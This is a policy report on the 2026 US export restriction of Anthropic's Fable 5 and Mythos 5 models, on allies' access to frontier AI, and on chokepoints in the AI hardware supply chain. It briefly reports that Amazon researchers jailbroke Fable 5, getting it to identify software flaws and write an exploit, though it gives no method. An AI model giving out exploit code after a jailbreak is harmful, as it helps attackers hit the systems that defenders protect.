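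At first, Anthropic decided which allies could use its most capable model. After restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it let selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including some in health care, power and water, use the model to search their own systems for flaws, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Foreign governments got less access. Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate the model at first, and that EU institutions openly demanded access. They had reason to hurry, because Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems within hours in a US government test. US agencies were also testing it for espionage, so a government without the model had to assume that a foreign intelligence service might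 search its networks with better tools than its own defenders had.

### The restriction of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public, with safeguards that blocked requests resembling hacking, including many harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defence. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

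Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Tech Policy Press reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the warning. On 12 June, after hours of tense calls with officials, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

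The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company explained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

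On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The partners that regained access were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer working for one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French power company could not.

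The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still working with the government on 30 June to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. Alongside its models' release, if not in return for it, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. It made no similar promise to any ally.

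### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills. Officials believed that the jailbreak had exposed a flaw in those safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI "czar", said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. According to Sacks's account, reported by Tom's Hardware, the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

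A second concern may have been that China had gained access to Mythos itself. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported this worry, though it was unclear which organisation had used the model or how. This would help explain why Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, as well as the public version with the jailbreak.

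Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat. It argued that no safeguard in the industry was perfect, and that a rule of recalling models over one narrow failure would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

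Anthropic later published more of its evidence. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5, its own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, Chinese military intelligence could already use a Chinese model for most of what the shutdown denied it.

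However, the comparison comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own. It also covers only what Amazon's researchers tried, while officials had to judge within hours what a determined attacker might do next. According to Anthropic, CAISI has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are extremely strong, which supports the company's view of the danger. But Anthropic built a filter within three weeks that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, so the kind of fix officials wanted was feasible, although the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

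The Trump administration and Anthropic also disagree about the phone calls. A senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) notes that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it sought to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the controls by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The government later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.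 Either explanation is uncomfortable for allies, because they lost access through a dispute they had no part in.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities that Lutnick cited:

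- **The Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **The military-intelligence rule** in the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

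The military-intelligence rule matches the danger Lutnick described, but not the breadth of the order, which also applied to Canadians and Danes. In a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's steps for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether it had tested rival models by the same standard.

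Whether an AI model counts as "technology" under these rules is uncertain. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick's letter did not name that item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might control, each of which would affect different people.

| What is controlled | Argument for | Difficulty | Who loses access |
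|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model | The government abandoned its rule listing weights in 2025 | Foreign employees who handle the weights |
| Dangerous outputs | Instructions for an attack may be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool | The letter named the models, not particular outputs or tools | Foreign users who get past the filters |
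| Any use of the model | Filters may fail, and a rival can copy a model from its answers | Users never receive the weights or the code | All foreign users |

The most far-reaching part of Lutnick's order is also the part with the least clear legal basis. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as not being an export, as long as the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. The bill would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

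The government's best argument is that distillation, which copies a model from its answers, transfers much of the technology without the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not enough. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports explicitly exclude finished programs. In 2016 the department also explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Under the present rules, the case against treating remote use as an export looks stronger. The policy question is more evenly balanced, because an attacker who uses Mythos over the internet gets its hacking ability without the weights.

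The order covered Anthropic's staff because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa could therefore need a licence to open a file that an American colleague can read without one. US permanent residents are exempt. The legal case for applying the rule is strongest for employees who handle the model weights, because they do receive the technology. But barring them could remove some of the people best able to fix a jailbreak. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5.

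Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave the judge less reason to decide the case. No ruling was known by early December 2026, so the government could use the same method again without a court having decided whether it is legal.

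### The G7 talks at Évian

The leaders of the G7 met at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreigners use advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. If a country were the partner, its government could decide which hospitals and banks needed the model most. With companies as partners, the US government or the developer could choose among them, and a foreign government might have no say in which of its own critical infrastructure got access.

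French President Emmanuel Macron urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). At a lunch on the last day, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but that nothing binding followed.

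The G7 leaders agreed to share data, conduct impartial evaluations and develop common standards for assessing AI models, according to text quoted in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate". These measures concern knowledge about models and do not entitle an ally to use one. Macron expected progress on access within weeks, but in mid-July Bitter still described the trusted-partner programme only as a reported initiative.

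CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that US officials had begun to decide which companies and other organizations could access the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approved releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that American businesses were unsure how to become trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. Allies were in an even weaker position, because the order does not mention foreign governments as partners.

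Even Britain's special access was interrupted in September, when the AI companies turned away the UK's AI Security Institute at the White House's request. Officials wanted an American review first, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration did not need export controls this time. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may now give Britain early access again, but they are not obliged to.

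By early December, no published G7 scheme had come to light. Allies could buy the public versions of American models, whose safeguards block some legitimate security work along with attacks. Their hospitals and power companies could still get a less restricted version only through a developer's own programme and with Washington's consent. In November, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reported a nine-government accord to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. The accord is not about access to models.

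### What allies can do

Seven months before the shutdown, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that most countries must either adopt American or Chinese models, which the supplier can restrict or degrade, or fall behind in science, industry and defence. Allies have at least four ways to respond, and can combine them.

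#### Rely on American access

Buying access costs little at first and, when it works, gives defenders the best model available without years of preparation. Its weakness is that access can end suddenly, as it did in June, when allies lost the models on a Friday evening with no notice. A G7 scheme could reduce this risk while leaving the United States in control. The exemption of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can separate known users from the general public. If the United States and its allies agreed in advance on a list of hospitals, banks and power companies, those users could keep their access while the two sides dealt with the next jailbreak.

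Allies can also keep a second model ready. Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, and the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy that an ally has already downloaded. But Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing open weights as models become more dangerous, so the open-weight models available to allies may fall further behind the best closed ones.

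#### Bargain with supply-chain strengths

The United States also depends on its allies. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. An ally could offer to keep supplying such goods, or to enforce export controls on China, in return for guaranteed access to models. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because inspectors can track numbered machines. If so, the goods these allies supply are easier to control than software.

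The main problem with an ally threatening to withhold chipmaking machines is timing. The United States can cut off a model within hours, but an American chipmaker that stops receiving new machines can go on using the old ones. Withholding machines would also hurt the ally's own exporters and delay chips it needs. Most allies have no comparable leverage, so a bargain struck by the Netherlands might do nothing for Estonia unless the EU negotiated for all its members.

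European leaders have so far hinted at an exchange without making threats. At Évian the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of "complementary strengths", according to The National. She was referring to Europe's innovators and its market for industrial AI, not its chipmaking machines. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, would be an obvious place to raise the idea of an exchange.

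#### Host copies under joint safeguards

An ally could ask to keep a copy of the weights in a secure data centre on its own soil, with both governments supervising who uses it. American and local staff could guard the building together, and software could record every request. The copy could keep working during a dispute in Washington. Its legal status would also be clearer than that of remote access, because sending weights abroad looks much more like an export than answering a question over the internet does. The Commerce Department could therefore set its conditions once, in a licence, before any crisis.

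Every additional copy, however, gives thieves another target, and stolen weights can't be recovered. A developer would also have to trust a foreign government with its most valuable asset. The United States might insist on a way to disable the copy remotely, which would restore the dependence the ally was trying to escape. Without updates, the copy would soon fall behind, because models' hacking ability is growing quickly. The plan therefore protects an ally better against a sudden interruption than against a long dispute.

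#### Build models together

Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized AI countries, which they call "bridge powers", to build frontier models jointly. The nearest precedents are Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Researchers would work together at a few core facilities, and members would contribute money, computing, data or staff. Members would share the licences to the resulting models, either equally or according to their contributions. No single government could then cut off the others as easily as the US government did in June.

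The partners would start far behind the United States in computing capacity. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000, about 7% as much. Abecassis and colleagues expect planned European data centres to reduce the shortage, with five sites of at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. They also see many possible recruits, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who now work for American companies, so the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave their jobs.

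The blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster behind it $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. These projections are rough and assume that past growth rates will continue. A partnership would also have to pay for failed experiments and for a new model every few months, and its members would have to agree on all of this quickly.

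The partnership would also need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The United States could restrict these under export rules it has used for years, whereas its power to restrict remote access to a model is legally uncertain. The partners would still be better off than a customer of Fable 5, because installed chips keep running after a supplier stops selling them. But another frontier developer could make the race more dangerous, as extra competitors can in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

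The blueprint assumes that the partners have time to catch up, but a hospital needs to find its security flaws before attackers get a model like Mythos. Joint development therefore can't replace access to American models over the next year or two, though it could improve the terms on which allies get that access later. France is already pursuing both. At Évian, Macron asked for access to American models and promised more money for French ones in case cooperation failed.

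## Where the supply of AI hardware can be cut

An ally can bargain with its place in the hardware supply chain only if customers would struggle to replace what it sells. A rival that wants to cut off supply needs the same advantage. A step in the chain is a chokepoint if it passes three tests:

- **Concentration:** one company or country provides most of the supply.
- **Lack of substitutes:** buyers can't switch to another product or manage with less.
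- **Time to rebuild:** new suppliers would take years to fill the gap.

A high market share in one step of production is, by itself, weak evidence that supply can be cut there. Taiwanese companies assemble most AI servers, but they do so in several countries, and another electronics firm could learn the work within months. The effect of a cut also depends on whether the step produces chips or the means of making them. If a chip factory stops, its customers run short within months, whereas a halt in deliveries of chipmaking machines would at first only keep factories from expanding.

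### From chip design to data centre

Engineers design a chip with software that arranges billions of transistors and checks that the design will work. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA sell roughly three-quarters of this software. In May 2025 the US government stopped them from selling it to China without a licence, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later. Chinese engineers could keep using their existing copies, but each new manufacturing process needs updated software, so a longer restriction would have done more harm each year.

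Nvidia sells the most AI chips. AMD, Google and Amazon design alternatives, and Huawei leads in China. A new design takes two or three years, and customers must then adapt programs they wrote for Nvidia's chips. The four American companies mostly rely on the same manufacturer, so switching from Nvidia to Google would protect a customer from a dispute with Nvidia, but not from a fire at the factory that makes both companies' chips.

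Chip factories print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies, according to Daily Sabah's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast on growing AI chip demand*. ASML said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027. TrendForce (2025), citing Reuters, described a Chinese prototype, finished in early 2025 with parts from older ASML machines, that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

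Chip fabrication is concentrated in one company, TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC earned 75% of the revenue of the world's contract chipmakers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, while South Korea's Samsung earned 6% and China's SMIC 5%. These figures include older, cheaper chips, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC. TSMC could not cover a loss of production with its own spare capacity. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), customers had booked all of its capacity in two of the processes that matter most for AI, 5/4 nanometre and 3 nanometre. Even TSMC takes years to build a new plant. It announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

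An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it to supply data fast enough. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts the shares of this market in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix and 33% for Samsung, both Korean, and 18% for the American company Micron. Samsung's share was only 15% a year earlier, so an established memory maker can gain a large part of the market within about a year. That would help little if a crisis closed both Korean companies' factories. CXMT, a Chinese company, had reached 10% of the market for ordinary memory but was not listed among the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

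Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, and Counterpoint found that demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter. Many packages contain an insulating film supplied almost entirely by Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company.

Companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the finished units into servers. Cables and switches link thousands of servers so that they can train one model together. Nvidia and Broadcom provide many of the switch chips, while Chinese companies such as Innolight are among the largest makers of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. The data centre also needs electricity. Several companies make large transformers and gas turbines, but they have so many orders that a buyer can wait years for delivery.

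The replacement times below are rough and assume that money is available.

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States, Germany | Three companies, about three-quarters | Several years |
| Chip design | United States, China | Nvidia leads | Two to three years |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | One company, 100% | Five years to more than a decade |
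| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC, 75% of contract chipmaking | Four to five years for a new plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Two Korean companies, 83% | About a year from an existing maker, much longer from a new one |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC leads | One to two years |
| Server assembly | Taiwanese companies in several countries | Several large firms | Months |
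| Networking | United States, China | Several firms | Months to two years |
| Power equipment | United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea | Several firms with long queues | Two to five years |

### Minerals, gases and chemicals

The steps above depend on materials that cost little compared with the chips. For many of these materials, a country's share of refining matters more than its share of mining, because a mine can't help a chipmaker if its ore has to be refined in a rival country.

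Gallium is the clearest case, because China produces almost all of the world's raw gallium. Manufacturers use it in lasers for optical links and in efficient power supplies. Refiners extract it only as a by-product when they turn bauxite, the ore of aluminium, into alumina. Australia and Guinea mine more bauxite than China but produce little of the gallium. China also refines more than half of the world's germanium, which goes into optical fibre and some high-speed chips.

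China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some go into powerful magnets for hard disks, cooling fans and the motors that position silicon wafers inside lithography machines, and others are used to polish the wafers. Because China does nearly all the refining, a new mine in Australia or California adds little security unless someone also builds a refinery outside China.

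Chipmakers use helium mainly for cooling. Helium blown across the back of a wafer during etching carries away heat and keeps the temperature even (Chan, 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. Another gas such as neon could replace helium in some uses, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

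Japanese companies dominate the market for advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat a wafer before printing. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresists and two other chip chemicals to South Korea during a diplomatic dispute. Korean factories kept running, partly because they had stocks and could get licences, but their owners and the Korean government began funding local alternatives.

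Producers melt silicon in crucibles made of exceptionally pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines there in September 2024. One of the two operators resumed production after about two weeks, before the crucible makers' stocks ran out. Spruce Pine passes the tests for concentration and lack of substitutes, but the storm did too little damage to show how long the mines would take to rebuild.

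### Time to survive and time to recover

The stoppage at the quartz mines caused so little trouble because stocks outlasted it. David Simchi-Levi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues developed two measures for this kind of comparison and applied them at the carmaker Ford. Time to survive is how long a company can keep producing after it loses a supplier, and time to recover is how long full supply takes to return. A company loses no output if its time to survive is longer than its time to recover.

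Suppose a chip factory needs 100 units of a gas each week and gets 60 from one supplier and 40 from several others. It has 300 units in storage when the large supplier shuts down for 20 weeks. At full speed the factory draws 60 units a week from storage, so its time to survive is five weeks. For the other 15 weeks it can run at only 40% of capacity, so it loses 15 × 0.6, or nine weeks of output.

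Suppose other suppliers can send an extra 20 units a week from the ninth week. The factory still runs at 40% for three weeks but then at 60% for 12 weeks, and the loss falls to 6.6 weeks. The table shows the effect of adding two more precautions, one after the other.

| Factory's position | When the store runs out | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 units in store, no new supply | End of week 5 | 9 weeks |
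| New supply of 20 units from week 9 | End of week 5 | 6.6 weeks |
| As above, with 600 units in store | End of week 11 | 3.6 weeks |
| As above, and recycling cuts the need to 90 units a week | During week 15 | 1.8 weeks |

The calculation assumes that output falls in proportion to the gas supply. In a real factory it may fall faster, because some machines can't run below a minimum flow. A factory with spare capacity could make up the lost output later, but TSMC's most important AI processes have none, so its customers would probably never recover the lost weeks of output.

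If deliveries stop, a supply chain can keep producing only until the first essential part runs out. A company with six months of memory chips and two weeks of packaging film can make complete AI processors for only two weeks. Governments therefore learn little from a company's average stocks. They need to know which part would run out first, but suppliers often treat that as a commercial secret.

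### China's mineral controls

In December 2024 China banned, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. In May its exports of rare-earth magnets fell to about a quarter of their level a year earlier, and Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week.

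China announced much wider controls in October 2025. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, some goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Officials would judge applications involving the most advanced chips case by case, so the rules could have applied to a factory in Taiwan or a lithography plant in the Netherlands. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, China suspended the October measures and its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Both suspensions began in November 2025 and were to last a year.

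When the year ended, China extended both suspensions, but only into January 2027. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October controls to 10 January while it negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that on 24 November it extended the other pause to 27 January. China still requires licences for the seven rare earths. It also still bans sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

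A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill and flexibility. The extension also shows how easily China can keep up the pressure. A two-month pause is shorter than the time a chipmaker needs to test and approve a new supplier, so a cautious buyer will build up stocks in case the controls return.

There is less evidence that the controls have slowed AI. No major chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of gallium, and the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of its annual output. The estimate is low partly because factories use small amounts and can pay much higher prices for the remaining supply. Dysprosium and terbium may give China more leverage, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need larger quantities and have already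 had to stop work without them.

### Nexperia and the cheap chips

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of it, fearing that Wingtech was moving operations and intellectual property to China (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch court weighs Nexperia control battle with China's Wingtech*). Nexperia makes wafers in Europe but sends most of them to China for packaging and testing. China responded to the takeover by blocking exports from those packaging plants.

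Honda had to halt production at a factory in Mexico, according to Macau Daily Times' *What to know about the crisis at chipmaker Nexperia*. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plant. Some carmakers bought wafers in Europe and shipped them to China themselves, according to Automotive Logistics' *Carmakers take matters into their own hands to address Nexperia semiconductor shortage*.

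The Dutch government gave up its control of Nexperia within two months to calm relations with China, but the company remained split. In December the Chinese unit told customers it could operate on its own throughout 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. In February 2026 a Dutch court ordered an investigation and kept its earlier measures against the owner in place, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026).

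Nexperia doesn't make AI processors, but its case still matters for AI. An AI server contains many simple chips that control its power supply, and a missing part worth a few cents can delay a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The dispute also exposed packaging and testing as a step that governments had mostly overlooked. A country can own a chip factory and still depend on a rival for this step, and Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia's standoff puts a core part of the chip supply chain* points out that China's countermeasures targeted it, not rare earths or lithography.

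### Helium, gas and the 2026 Iran war

The Iran war that began on 28 February 2026 cut off Qatar's helium supply. On 2 March, after Iranian drone attacks, QatarEnergy stopped production at Ras Laffan, the complex that makes all of Qatar's helium as a by-product of natural gas. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out. Qatar expected damage from further strikes on 18 and 19 March to reduce its annual helium exports by 14% even after shipping resumed.

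East Asia's chipmakers looked badly exposed. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan got almost 88% of its rare gas imports from there in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Liquid helium is also hard to store, because an insulated shipping container keeps it cold for only 35 to 48 days before it warms and escapes. About 200 of these containers, worth roughly $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East, so even suppliers with helium to sell had trouble moving it.

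The loss of Qatar's helium did not halt chip production, despite fears that it would. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, found in June that factories were still running normally, and TSMC expected no significant effect. Chip companies use only about a quarter of the world's helium, or some 48 million cubic metres a year, and the world still produced about 127 million without Qatar. Helium is such a small part of the cost of a chip that manufacturers could outbid almost all other buyers. They also had long-term contracts and stocks of helium. One new storage cavern in Texas can hold 85 million cubic metres. If it were full and no one else used it, it would supply the whole chip industry for well over a year.

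The two measures can mislead if time to recover is measured only at the disrupted site. Qatar thought Ras Laffan would need at least three years to recover fully, but chipmakers could replace its helium within months because their time to recover depended on the quickest other source. By July, the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

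Other buyers paid for this through higher prices. The spot price of helium had doubled by March and tripled by October, according to *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Spot sales are normally only about 2% of the market, but contract prices rose too. Nippon Sanso, a large Japanese supplier, raised its prices by more than 30% from July, according to Chiang's *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (2026).

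Governments then made the shortage worse for each other. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own users, and China banned them temporarily on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, saw the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last. The United States had sold its federal helium reserve in 2024. In October 2026 it declared helium a critical material, which gives producers more access to federal finance and brings closer monitoring, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. By November, Marketplace had heard of no chip plant closing, though one American manufacturer said a supplier was restricting its helium allocation.

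The war's effect on energy could last longer. The March strikes cut Qatar's capacity to produce liquefied natural gas by 17% for up to five years, according to Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure*. Taiwan had been buying about a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar. It can buy gas elsewhere at a higher price as long as ships can reach the island. If they couldn't, its power stations would run short of gas long before its chipmakers ran out of helium, because Taiwan produces almost half of its electricity from gas and stores only about 11 days' supply.

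### What a blockade of Taiwan would cost

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would stop the island's fuel imports and chip exports. In December 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of yearly economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion in sales by companies that need Taiwanese chips. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would reduce world output by 5% in its first year, or about $5 trillion, and that a war would reduce it by about 10%.

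The figures measure different things, so they aren't the low and high ends of one range. Rhodium counted business that would be at risk and left out sanctions and most knock-on effects. Its total also includes sales, so it can include the value of one chip several times as the chip passes from the chipmaker to a computer company and then a shop. Bloomberg modelled the change in total output and included the effects on trade and financial markets.

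TSMC's sales were $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $3 billion a week, so a six-month closure would cost it about $80 billion in sales. Most of the estimated trillions in losses therefore come from products that customers couldn't finish and from panic and disrupted trade beyond the chip industry. Honda's halted factory shows that such knock-on losses are real, but the helium shortage shows that companies can adapt much better than forecasters expect.

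Adapting to a loss of TSMC's chips would be far harder than adapting to the helium shortage. Helium buyers had a large second producer in the United States and could outbid users who needed the gas less. The leading chip processes have no second producer of similar size, and almost all of TSMC's important customers would be bidding against each other. Both estimates also predate a rise in TSMC's share of contract chipmaking, from 66% in the third quarter of 2024 to 75%. A one-month blockade that let food and fuel through might cost a small fraction of $5 trillion, while the chip losses from a year without power could be larger than either study assumed. The estimates show the scale of the danger, but they are too uncertain for a government to use in deciding how much to spend on a spare factory.

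Existing data centres would keep running through a blockade, so the countries with the most installed chips would keep their lead, and other countries would find it harder to catch up.

### Shortage, coercion, sabotage and tampering

A supply chain can fail because goods are scarce, a government withholds them, someone attacks a plant, or the goods that arrive are unsafe. A precaution against one of these problems can be useless against another.

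In an ordinary shortage, which nobody is trying to prolong, stocks, recycling and second suppliers all help, and high prices encourage new production. Governments can also agree on who should get scarce supplies first and warn each other early, as joint monitoring schemes such as Pax Silica are meant to do. Secret stockpiling and export bans make the shortage worse, as they did with helium.

A government that cuts off supply to pressure others can restore it whenever it chooses. It may do so just as a foreign competitor opens a refinery, to lower prices and drive the competitor out of business. Private investors know this, so high prices alone may not produce a second supplier. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed the American rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. Such guarantees cost taxpayers money when Chinese supplies are cheap, which is also when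 the refinery most needs them. Threatening to withhold something in return, such as chips, may also deter a government from cutting supply, but it can't prevent disruptions caused by natural disasters such as hurricanes.

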